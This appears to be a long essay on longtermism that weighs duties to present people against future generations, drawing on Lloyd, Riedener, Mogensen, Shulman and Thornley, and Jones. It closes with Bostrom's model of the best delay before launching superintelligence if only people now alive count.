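It also matters whether we are causing the danger. Unruh (2023), in *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences*, discusses the common view that harming people is harder to justify than failing to protect them. Suppose the donor owns the factory that makes the lethal additive, and can either stop making it or spend the same money on the child's operation. If she pays for the operation, her factory will kill about 100 people. The child's parents could hardly ask her to do that, even though nobody yet knows who the victims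 will be.

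## Duties to family, community and contemporaries

So far the donor has been choosing between strangers, but most people spend most of their money and spare time on people they know. Suppose a nurse has two children and a mother who needs care, and her neighborhood food bank is short of volunteers. She could neglect them all to work extra shifts and give the money to research that might help people thousands of years from now. Nearly everyone would think that wrong, because she has special obligations to her family and at least some tie to her neighbors.

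Few longtermists would tell the nurse to do it, since even the argument from high stakes overrides only minor prerogatives. Such prerogatives are harder to invoke for the families who need malaria nets, because they are strangers to her, as are the people of the year 5000. If she owes more to the strangers alive today, it must be because they live at the same time as she does, or because of something that comes with that.

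### Closer generations as closer kin

Parents owe more to their children than to remote descendants, and perhaps the same is true of whole generations. Mogensen's *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?* examines this idea. The economist Nicholas Stern thought it was the only ethical argument for pure time preference with "some traction". It doesn't work well for an individual, since a random person in ten thousand years may be no more distantly related to that individual than a random person today. But the present generation as a whole is the parent of the next one and the grandparent of the one after. A government acting for everybody alive might therefore favor the next few generations as a parent favors a child.

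Riedener's objection to relying on relationships still applies to kinship, because even our most distant descendants would have at least as strong a claim on us as unrelated strangers alive today.

### Sharing a time

In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) defends a bolder view, which he calls Robust Temporalism. It holds that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, so we must sometimes save fewer people because they are nearer in time. His main case concerns a woman trapped for life in a military bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, the other will destroy a town of 6,000 in seventy years, and she can stop only one. Many of the people Lloyd has asked think she should save the 5,000.

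A 2003 survey by Shane Frederick gives Lloyd some support. Frederick asked how many lives a program would have to save in a hundred years to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324, which amounts to a discount of about 1.2% a year. Yet 64% of respondents also said that a death from pollution in a hundred years was as bad as one next year. Lloyd replies that they were judging how bad the deaths were, and could still think we have a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. That distinction is fair, but Lloyd also mentions a simpler explanation for the median of 324, which is that respondents may have doubted that the program would save anyone a century later.

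Lloyd explains why time should matter in terms of what each of us can affect. A person's "region of moral concern" is his term for the part of space and time she could still influence, given that nobody can change the past or send a signal faster than light. The woman in the bunker today and a resident of the first town in five days have almost the same region. As far as the laws of nature go, both could affect the next seventy years, whereas a resident of the second town in seventy years' time could not. Lloyd thinks that sharing the burden of moral concern for a region is a relationship somewhat like friendship or common nationality, and that it also creates special obligations.

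This has a great advantage over kinship, because two people in danger at the same moment share equal amounts of our region, however far away they live. The nurse would therefore have as strong a duty to save a stranger in Malawi as one in the next street.

But being able to affect the same events is a weak relationship. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, ask us to suppose that people today had owned slaves. The owners would share a duty to pay reparations, which future generations would not share with them. It would be absurd to think that having taken part in the same wrong strengthened the owners' duties to each other. Lloyd also accepts that his argument covers only moral agents, because beings without duties have no burden to share. That leaves out animals, and it seems to leave out babies and toddlers, who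 are a large share of the people malaria nets save.

### How much extra weight would be enough

Even if nearness matters, much depends on whether people count for less and less the more distant they are. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, there will be 10¹⁴ future people (100 million births a year for a million years), and $100 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of losing them by one in a trillion. If a future life counts for less than a present one, the expected benefit per $100, measured in present lives, is as follows.

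| Weight of a future life | Malaria nets | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to a present life | 0.025 | 100 |
| One-tenth | 0.025 | 10 |
| One-thousandth | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Falling by 1% for each year of delay | 0.025 | 0.01 |

(The 8 billion people now alive would add 0.008 to each figure for AI safety, which changes none of the comparisons.)

Suppose a future life counts for a fixed fraction of a present one. On a lower estimate of the future population, AI safety still does more good than helping people alive today unless that fraction is below 1 in 4,000. On the main estimate of 10²⁴ people, it does forty times as much good even when the fraction is one in a trillion. If the weight instead falls by 1% a year, all the people born more than a thousand years from now count for less than half a million present lives combined. With the same number of births each year, extending the future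 from a million years to a billion then adds practically nothing.

Lloyd rejects a weight on future lives that keeps falling toward zero. If it fell by 1% a year, saving one person today would take priority over saving a billion people about 2,100 years from now, and he finds any result of that kind extremely implausible. The weight he proposes falls at first and then levels off above zero, because special obligations only add to a general duty to save anyone we can. Lives in the very distant future would still count for less than lives today, but only by a fixed fraction.

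Lloyd thinks the fraction could still be small enough to favor malaria nets. On the lowest estimate he considers, reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology costs $0.10 per year of life, or $7 for a life of seventy years. The $3,500 that would save one person through nets would add 500 future lives if spent this way. Nets are the better choice if the fraction is somewhat below 1 in 500, and Lloyd finds it reasonable to think that saving one person tomorrow is more urgent than saving 500 in a million years.

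Many people would agree with Lloyd about the 500. But to defeat the longtermist argument on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the fraction would have to be below 1 in 40 trillion. The nurse should then save one person today rather than a billion in the distant future, which is the result Lloyd set out to avoid. His view can defeat the argument only if there are far fewer expected future lives than longtermists believe.

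A curve that levels off also makes duties change as time passes. If both missiles were due to launch several thousand years from now, still seventy years apart, the two towns would have nearly equal weight and a government should plan to save the 6,000. As the first launch came near, its duty would switch to saving the 5,000, so it would have some reason today to stop its successors from switching. Lloyd answers that duties to family can change in the same way. A man married to an archaeologist may have reason to fund a museum for her finds in perpetuity, even if he knows that he will one day be widowed, marry a cancer researcher, and want the money for his new wife's work.

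The weight we give to later generations also affects what a country owes its own poor. Lloyd discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that a large welfare state slows growth and so leaves the poor of later generations worse off. That loss matters a great deal if all generations count equally, but the spending is easier to defend if people alive today get extra weight. Less attractively, most of the temporalists Lloyd has talked to, who give this extra weight, also think it easier to justify harming people distant in time than people near in time. This would make them more willing to burn fossil fuels to relieve hunger today.

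### Who else could help

A better reason to favor people alive today may be that only their contemporaries can help them. Beard and Kaczmarek describe a mining disaster that leaves people injured in two shafts, A and B. A narrow tunnel lets rescuers pass from A to B but not back, so uninjured miners in A can help people in either shaft, while those in B can help only people in B. You are in A and can help one person. If everyone in A divided their concern equally between the shafts, the injured in B would receive more help in total. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that you should care more about those in A. They agree that everybody counts for one, but they take this to mean that everybody should receive an equal amount of care overall, even if each of us doesn't care equally about everybody.

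Later generations will be able to help one another, but only people alive now can help today's sick and poor. Beard and Kaczmarek leave open what we should do if we were sure that later generations would refuse to help one another.

They also think it unfair to expect us to do everything that we could do more easily than our descendants. A miner climbing out of a collapsed shaft might pass many trapped colleagues whom she could free more easily than rescuers from the surface could, but she may still expect the rescuers to do their share. The economist Kenneth Arrow made a similar point about investment. If a sacrifice today brings a small gain to every later generation forever, and every generation counts equally, the total gain outweighs the sacrifice. The same reasoning then justifies larger sacrifices, until the first generation has given up almost all its income.

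Beard and Kaczmarek find that giving priority to the present need not weaken the case for reducing existential risk. On their view, it mainly weakens our duty to make a good future slightly better. Much more is at stake in whether humanity has a future at all, so they think the duty to protect that future would lose little of its force. The mining cases support this view, because later generations cannot prevent an extinction that happens before they are born.

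The finding depends on how quickly the priority declines, and they don't give a rate. A weight that falls by 1% a year cuts the expected benefit of AI safety by a factor of 10,000 on the restricted estimate. Beard and Kaczmarek also suggest using the long-term rate of interest to judge whether a sacrifice for the future is fair. At 2% a year, a benefit a thousand years away would have to be about 400 million times as large as the sacrifice. Preventing extinction might pass this test if the future is big enough, but passing is much harder than their conclusion implies.

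### A life spent on the far future

In his chapter for the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*, Riedener asks how trying to care equally about the far future would affect a person. He assumes that a good life consists partly of objective goods, such as friendship and achievement, which are good for people whatever their attitude to them. He also assumes that people in a million years, if there are any, will live in ways we can't imagine. They may enjoy performances of moving magnets, or merge with each other as the highest form of friendship.

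Riedener's first argument is about authenticity. In his example, Leah teaches Zen, but she finds meditation tedious and doesn't really understand the philosophy. Riedener thinks something is wrong with her life because she promotes a value she doesn't appreciate. Someone who worked to give future people their magnet music would be in the same position. Longtermists are in a worse position because they don't know which goods they are promoting, whereas a donor to Oxfam knows roughly what makes the recipients' lives go well.

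The second argument is about meaning. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the child, Imani, with great devotion. Imani's happy life depends on both of them, but it gives more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's because Imani's virtues and friendships reflect Djamila's character and choices. If someone's spending on AI safety today leads to a wonderful life in a million years, that person's connection with that life is even more accidental than Egan's with Imani.

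Longtermists can reject either assumption. If wellbeing is just pleasure and the absence of pain, as hedonists believe, we can appreciate what we would be promoting. And our descendants may be more like us than Riedener expects. He considers the reply that even a one-in-10,000 chance of this would leave an expected 100 billion people like us whom longtermists could affect. He answers that this probability may be too high over hundreds of thousands of years, and that our influence on those people would still be almost entirely accidental.

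Another, simpler reply is that we can protect people from harm without sharing their pleasures. A doctor can save a patient without caring about the patient's religion or taste in music, and future people will presumably still want to avoid agony and early death.

Riedener uses the case of Kaya, an Eritrean politician with a gift for improving schools, to answer the objection that it is self-indulgent to worry about authenticity while other people's lives are at stake. Kaya could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating to improve conditions on Chinese factory farms. If she stays in politics out of commitment to her fellow Eritreans, she is not being selfish, and many would admire her. The example is convincing, but partly because consulting and donating would do only slightly more good.

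Riedener acknowledges that even if future people counted for a hundred-thousandth as much as we do, their numbers would still dominate. He therefore claims that at some point the priority of contemporaries stops depending on numbers. Someone who treated every job, vote and promise as a means to distant ends would be alienated from their own life, however many people they helped. This limits how far a person's life as a whole can be devoted to the far future, but it doesn't determine where any single donation should go. Riedener still thinks we should do much more for the far future than we do now.

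His argument also supports duties to family and community better than it supports duties to the distant poor. The nurse shapes her children's lives in detail, but when she buys malaria nets, her position is more like Egan's than Djamila's.

### How much the future can ask

Philosophers who ask whether morality demands too much have usually had in mind what the rich owe the poor. Mogensen (2021), in *Moral demands and the far future*, argues that the far future changes the problem. In an earlier talk, *What does the future ask of us?* (2019), he illustrates this with a standard economic model in which each generation decides how much of its output to save. The best share to save is roughly

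(*r* − *δ*)/(*ηr*),

where *r* is the return on capital, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *r* is 4%, *δ* is 0.1% and *η* is 1, every generation should save about 97% of what it produces.

A higher *η* reduces the demand, because later generations will be richer and need our savings less. At *η* = 2, the share falls to about 49%. But a higher *η* also means that rich people today owe far more to poor people today. Beard and Kaczmarek quote Stern and Chris Taylor, who pointed out that at *η* = 3 it would be worth taking money from a wealthy person to give to someone with a fifth as much, even if over 99% of it was lost in the transfer.

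Another common remedy is to let people give extra weight to their own interests. But if the nurse's death would cut the risk of extinction by just over a millionth of a percentage point, then on Bostrom's Earth-only estimate she would be required to die unless she could value her own life at more than 100 million times a stranger's. Mogensen calls such weights "beyond obscene".

The philosopher Liam Murphy proposes instead that we owe only our fair share of what everyone would have to do if everyone cooperated. This makes helping the poor much less burdensome, since many rich people would share the cost. In the savings model, however, assuming full cooperation makes our share larger, because our savings go on producing benefits indefinitely only if every later generation saves too.

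Defenders of demanding moral theories also point out that if the rich may keep their money, the poor bear a heavier burden than the rich would have borne by giving. This is a good argument for helping the poor, but Mogensen shows that it fails for the far future. Most people in a worse future would never have existed in a better one, so they have lost nothing unless their lives are not worth living. Today's poor, however, bear a very heavy burden if the donors who would have helped them must help the future instead.

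He thinks the most natural response is to deny that we must always do the most good and to limit what anyone has to sacrifice. This limit protects the nurse but not the families who need nets, because she could spend everything she is required to give on the far future.

### Posterity in ordinary morality

Longtermists can accept nearly all of the nurse's obligations to her family. Suppose she earns $60,000, gives away a tenth, and uses the rest of her money and her free time as her special obligations require. If she sends the $6,000 to AI safety instead of malaria nets, her mother and children lose nothing. Barrett and Schmidt reach a similar conclusion about politics. They find that several political values conflict with longtermism less obviously than they first seem to, and suggest that some of those values might support it.

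But $6,000 worth of nets would have saved about 1.5 lives a year. The nurse's duties to her own family give her no reason to put the people those nets would have saved ahead of future strangers. She needs a reason that applies to contemporaries she has never met, and the best one so far is that people in the future cannot help them.

Longtermists can also appeal to tradition. People have long planted trees, built cathedrals and founded schools for descendants they would never meet, and the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Beard and Kaczmarek think that working together on "Burkean" projects, which take many generations, gives people special reasons to care about one another. Someone who sees her work this way has a strong reason to prevent human extinction, since it would end everything earlier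 generations handed on to her. Riedener agrees that people might care authentically about humanity's long-term flourishing and find meaning in working for it.

These motives don't grow in proportion to the number of future people. A farmer who wants the land to stay in the family doesn't want it a trillion times more after learning that humans could settle the galaxy. Riedener makes the same point about the flourishing of the species, which may be valuable without outweighing every nearer concern. Tradition gives us reason to set something aside for posterity, but most people who plant trees for their great-grandchildren think they should look after a sick parent first.

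## Government spending on catastrophes, counted in present lives

A pandemic that ended human history would kill everyone alive today, including families who need malaria nets, so even a person who cares only about present people has reason to prevent it. Shulman and Thornley (2025), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that saving present lives would by itself justify hundreds of billions of dollars of government spending on prevention. If they are right, governments can do much of what longtermists want for reasons that critics of longtermism already accept.

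### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley use cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already apply to rules on road safety and pollution. This method requires a dollar value for small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. US agencies estimate it mainly from the extra wages people accept for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation put it at $11.8 million for 2021 and $14.2 million for 2025.

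Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

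The calculation has five steps.

1. A decade of preventive measures would cost $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. About $176 billion would pay for biodefense, such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment, and $122 billion for a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety and nuclear risk would get up to $10 billion each.
2. The measures would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
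3. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
4. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department's range for 2021, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
5. They assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate that US regulators use, leaves $646 billion.

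About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious, but step 2 is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

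The package as a whole could also pass the test even if parts of it fail. On the cautious assumptions, the wastewater network alone would have to lower the risk by about 0.024 points to be worth its price to Americans alive today.

### How low the risk can be

The calculation uses the reduction in risk but not the level of risk. If the risk is lower than Ord thinks, though, the same measures will presumably reduce it by fewer percentage points. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of the 1.85% risk, and 0.5 points is just over a quarter. If those proportions stay fixed, the $400 billion buys Americans now alive the following benefits.

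| Risk of global catastrophe over a century | Cautious assumptions | Less cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | $517 billion | $6.4 trillion |
| 10% | $293 billion | $3.6 trillion |
| 5% | $143 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| 1% | $28 billion | $350 billion |

The case for the spending therefore fails if the risk is below about 13% on the cautious assumptions, or below about 1.1% on the others. The wiki page *Toby Ord*, which excerpts the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that superforecasters (people with unusually accurate prediction records) put the chance of extinction by 2100 at a sixteenth of Ord's 16%. That is about 1%, close to the lower figure. But a disaster that kills five billion people is more likely than extinction, so even these forecasters might find the spending worthwhile.

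The pandemic measures have a better argument behind them, which doesn't rely on forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly probability of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost.

Smaller countries would benefit less from the same package. A country with a fifth of the US population and the same value of a statistical life would get a fifth of the benefit. On the cautious assumptions, that would be less than the cost of funding the whole package alone. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost.

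The economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums for AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time, half of which spending could remove. A person's remaining life at that point is worth about 120 years of consumption, so people should be willing to give up 1% × ½ × 120 = 0.6 of a year's income to remove that half. In his model it is best to spend nothing only if

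*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1,

where *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years available and *W* is the willingness to pay. With *ξ* at one half, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. If the risk is only 0.1%, the left side falls to 0.3 and the best policy is to spend nothing. Across ten million simulations with risks between 0 and 2%, the average is 8.1% of GDP, although a third of the simulations recommend no spending at all.

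An average of 8.1% is four times the share of income that minimal longtermism might absorb, so leaving out future people doesn't guarantee modest demands on the present. On Jones's assumptions, though, people would be spending the money to improve their own chances of survival.

### Good value compared with what

Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about five million expected lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. A 0.5-point reduction would lower the cost to $16,000 per life, still four times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. The spending passes the American test because Americans will pay millions of dollars to prevent one expected death among themselves. That is a good answer to a taxpayer who asks why the government should bother, but not to someone who thinks longtermists neglect the global poor, since the same money would help the poor more if spent on nets,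 as long as there were families who needed them.

Scott Alexander made a broader claim in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He argued that longtermism and "thoughtful short-termism" rarely lead to different choices, because AI or a pandemic might soon kill "you and everyone you know". Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety but doubts total utilitarianism and does not really consider himself a longtermist, argued much the same in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022). He thinks it is enough to believe that AI has at least a 1% chance, and engineered disease at least a 0.1% chance, of causing extinction in his lifetime. Both were advising other effective altruists on how to persuade newcomers. Mollie Gleiberman reads the argument as a choice of message, but it also depends on numbers that anyone can check.

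Nanda's percentages measure the size of the problem, but a donor also needs to know how much a given sum would reduce it. Alexander comes closer to estimating this. He reckons that lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 present lives in expectation. Saving that many through GiveWell's charities would cost about $30 million, and he thinks the same sum spent on existential risk could probably achieve a much larger reduction. But Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety imply that $30 million would lower the risk by only 0.3 in a million. At that rate, GiveWell's charities would save about three times as many present lives for the same money.

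Eli Lifland made a fuller comparison in his reply, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), estimating that saving one present life costs $375 through AI safety, $1,000 through preventing pandemics and $4,500 through global health. He considers these figures so rough that the options are about equally good, even though the figures seem to favor Alexander. For pandemics, for example, he starts with a study that implies $104,000 per life and divides by about a hundred, because the study presents its estimate as conservative and because the same work would prevent smaller outbreaks.

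One commenter on Lifland's post says the first billion dollars is likely to do far more good per dollar than later spending, perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. Even a tenfold drop in effectiveness would raise Lifland's AI figure to $3,750, close to the cost of saving a life with nets. Another commenter points out that many of the people the work protects later this century have not yet been born.

If we count only present lives, then, rich governments have a strong reason to spend much more on preventing catastrophes than they do. A donor who could buy bed nets has a much weaker reason to switch to existential risk, and on some reasonable figures has none.

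### Stopping at what citizens would pay

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to ask governments only for spending that passes a cost-benefit test. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss could justify almost any burden on the living. It might pay researchers large salaries to abandon slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it. They also think it would be wrong to impose it on citizens who don't want it.

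The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein have argued that cost-benefit analysis should include what people would pay for their moral commitments, such as protecting wilderness, foreigners or future generations. US regulators have sometimes done this. The Justice Department, for example, considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay for rules on access for disabled people when it assessed those rules. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to benefit the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. Longtermists may try to persuade people to pay more. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who thought extinction was uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

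This rule is about who decides, and it has a drawback. Elected leaders have sometimes been right to act before most voters would have been willing to pay, and many people think the abolition of slavery was such a case. The rule also protects poor people abroad no more than it protects future people, because both count only as far as American voters care about them.

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to keep to this limit in private as well as public, even after governments have funded everything that passes the test. Otherwise voters may fear that longtermists with power would sacrifice the living, and exclude them from power altogether. They compare this to Parfit's example of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if he can be trusted to pay once they reach town. But a politician who promised to keep to the limit, accepted deontic strong longtermism and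 cared only about results would have an enormous reason to break the promise once in office. Voters have more reason to believe a longtermist who thinks that promises and consent limit what anyone may do for the future.

Citizens may also value preventing catastrophes too little even for their own good. In Nonzero's *The Case for Shorttermism* (2022), Robert Wright observes that a bioweapon or a nuclear war could kill today's voters and their children, yet few voters ask candidates about either. He doubts that mentioning people in the year 2323 will help. Shulman and Thornley attribute this neglect partly to a collective action problem, since anyone who works for a safer world bears much of the burden and gets little of the benefit. They think longtermists are well suited to do that work on everyone's behalf.

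### Where the two outlooks still part

Shulman and Thornley claim that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. Some of the best measures, such as AI safety research, would be funded under both policies, and each extra measure tends to reduce risk by less than the one before. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak destroys humanity's future, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance reduces the total risk by half a percentage point. If early detection has already halved the second chance, the same research reduces it by only a quarter of a point.

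A quarter of a point is still an enormous benefit to a strong longtermist. On the cautious assumptions, a $1 trillion project that lowered the risk of extinction by 0.01 points would be worth less than $100 billion to Americans now alive, so it would fail the test badly. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, the same project would save ten billion lives at $100 each, a fortieth of what it costs to save a life with nets. "Almost as much" is therefore enough for someone who wants the world to be reasonably safe, but not for someone who accepts this calculation.

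The gap is widest for refuges, which are large shelters where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A perfect refuge for 10,000 Americans would save about 100 expected lives over the decade, worth about $700 million before discounting. If it also lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million, it would save 100 million expected future lives on the restricted estimate. People now alive have little reason to pay for refuges, except to benefit future generations.

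A present-only policy can also ignore many very small risks that a strong longtermist has to take seriously. Such risks raise a problem for cost-benefit analysis. Critics of particle accelerators have worried that one might destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that the judge Richard Posner valued a life at only $50,000 when considering this danger, because what people will pay for safety isn't proportional to the risk. *The Black Hole Case* objects that a life is worth the same however likely it is to end, and uses the standard $5 million. For a one-in-a-billion risk to eight billion people, Posner's value justifies spending $400,000 on prevention, and the standard value justifies $40 million. Adding 10¹⁴ future lives at the standard value raises this to about $500 billion.

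Counting only present lives can justify spending more on preventing nuclear war than strong longtermism would. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently ruins humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. With a fixed budget, strong longtermists would therefore probably move some money from nuclear weapons to AI and pandemics. The case for moving it depends on how well the survivors of a nuclear war would recover. Alexandrie and Eden explain in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025) that saving a given share of present lives by preventing extinction is better for the long run than saving the same share by preventing a smaller disaster only if the population would partly recover from the smaller one. If a war killed half of humanity and halved the size of every later generation, half of all future lives would be lost.

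MacAskill warned in a reply to Alexander that the agreement between the two outlooks is fragile. More money for existential risk could use up the projects that benefit everybody, and new evidence could make the near-term danger look smaller. People who care only about how AI affects those now alive might also decide that its benefits, perhaps including immortality, are worth some risk of extinction, and so want AI built sooner.

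## When to build superintelligence if only existing people count

MacAskill's warning about AI concerns a case where the interests of present people and the far future may conflict, and those who count only the living favor moving faster. Bostrom has argued from both perspectives. His 2013 calculations suggested that tiny reductions in extinction risk were worth almost any present sacrifice. But in 2003 he had already noted that someone who counts only existing people might want faster technology, and in 2026 he tried to calculate how much faster.

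### What a second of delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that an advanced civilization could support people with the energy that stars now pour into empty space. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10¹³ stars, that each could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. Together the stars could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lives for about a century, every century's delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for each second of delay. If the stars supported only biological people, at ten billion per star, the loss would still be over ten trillion lives a second.

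This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. But Bostrom thinks a total utilitarian should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last for years or decades. If the resources last a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of them, which is as bad as a 1% chance of losing them all. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. (Later writers usually mean the loss from extinction when they speak of astronomical waste, as the reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out, but Bostrom meant the loss from delay.)

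If only existing people count, when to build superintelligence depends on how long those people could live. If none of them will live to see the stars settled, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom thought this loss comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, which makes preventing it very important but not always the top priority. However, he also thought it overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough against aging in our lifetimes below about 1%. People who lived to see one might live for an enormously long time. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone against the risk that people die of old age while waiting for superintelligence.

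### A model for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to AI that far surpasses human abilities. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse aging.

In the basic model, people now alive have 40 years left on average, so one in 40 dies each year. After a successful launch, those still alive have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, so they live another 1,400 years on average. A failed launch kills everyone at once. Safety research cuts the risk of failure by a fixed proportion every year.

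If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 would be more than 40. If success added only 20 years to the average life, launching would still be better at any risk below a third.

When waiting is possible, the delay that gives people now alive the longest lives on average is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

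where *p* is the risk today, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after success (1/40 and 1/1,400), and *r* is −ln(1 − *g*) if research cuts the risk by a proportion *g* each year. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately.

If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. Some experts give figures that high. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50%, although he isn't estimating the risk of a launch today.

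| Delay | Risk at launch | People now alive who die before launch | Average years left to people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 700 |
| 9.4 years | 18.6% | 21% | 910 |
| 20 years | 6.1% | 39% | 813 |
| 50 years | 0.3% | 71% | 429 |
| Never launch | none | everyone | 40 |

Each year of waiting removes about a tenth of the remaining risk, but 2.5% of people die during that year. Once the risk falls below 18.6%, removing a tenth of it no longer makes up for those deaths, so if the risk started at 20%, people now alive would do best to wait only eight months.

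A total utilitarian would wait much longer. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, as in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, waiting 50 years instead of the 9.4 that are best for people alive today saves about 18 trillion expected lives. Bostrom's 2003 calculation makes another year of delay worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk by more than one in a billion, which here means waiting about 170 years. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, the best delay shrinks to about 38 years. That is still four times the best delay for people alive today, and about 60% of them would die before it ended.

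### How much depends on the inputs

The best delay Bostrom calculates for the 50% case rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people discount later years of life at 3% a year. It falls to 6.7 if life after success is also twice as good, then rises to 8.4 if each extra year of life is also worth a little less than the one before.

The pace of safety research matters more. If research halves the risk every year, a wait of 3.9 years is long enough. If it removes only 1% of the risk each year, the basic model favors launching at once even at a 50% risk, because people would die faster than the danger receded. In more detailed versions of the model, researchers learn fastest when they can study the finished system. Bostrom therefore favors moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely.

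The death rate in the model is too high for short delays. A rate of one in 40 people a year would mean 200 million annual deaths, but the actual number is 62 million, or 170,000 a day, because most people now alive are too young to be likely to die soon. Putting the actual rate into the formula gives a delay of nearly 20 years. The right answer is probably between 9 and 20 years, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

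The number of years that success would add to people's lives matters just as much. If it added only 20 years to the average life, people now alive should wait until the risk had fallen to about 6%, which would take nearly 20 years.

The best delay also differs from person to person. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth a year, someone with five years left should want to launch immediately, while a child with 70 years left should want to wait about 14 years. Bostrom adds that poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain from a launch, so giving priority to the worst off favors launching earlier. Critics of longtermism usually appeal to these same people when arguing against taking speculative ideas about AI too seriously.

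But life-extending treatments would have to reach the people alive today. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, even if superintelligence carried no risk.

### Objections from people now alive

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but building a superintelligence that might kill everyone would put billions of people at risk without theirs. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks builders should first have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He also suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. If he's right, a government that went ahead for people's own good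 would be overriding their wishes.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objects in the forum discussion that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives; they also want their children to do well and the world not to end. Bostrom accepts this but points out that people also want their parents to live, which favors speed. That is a fair answer about families, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue.

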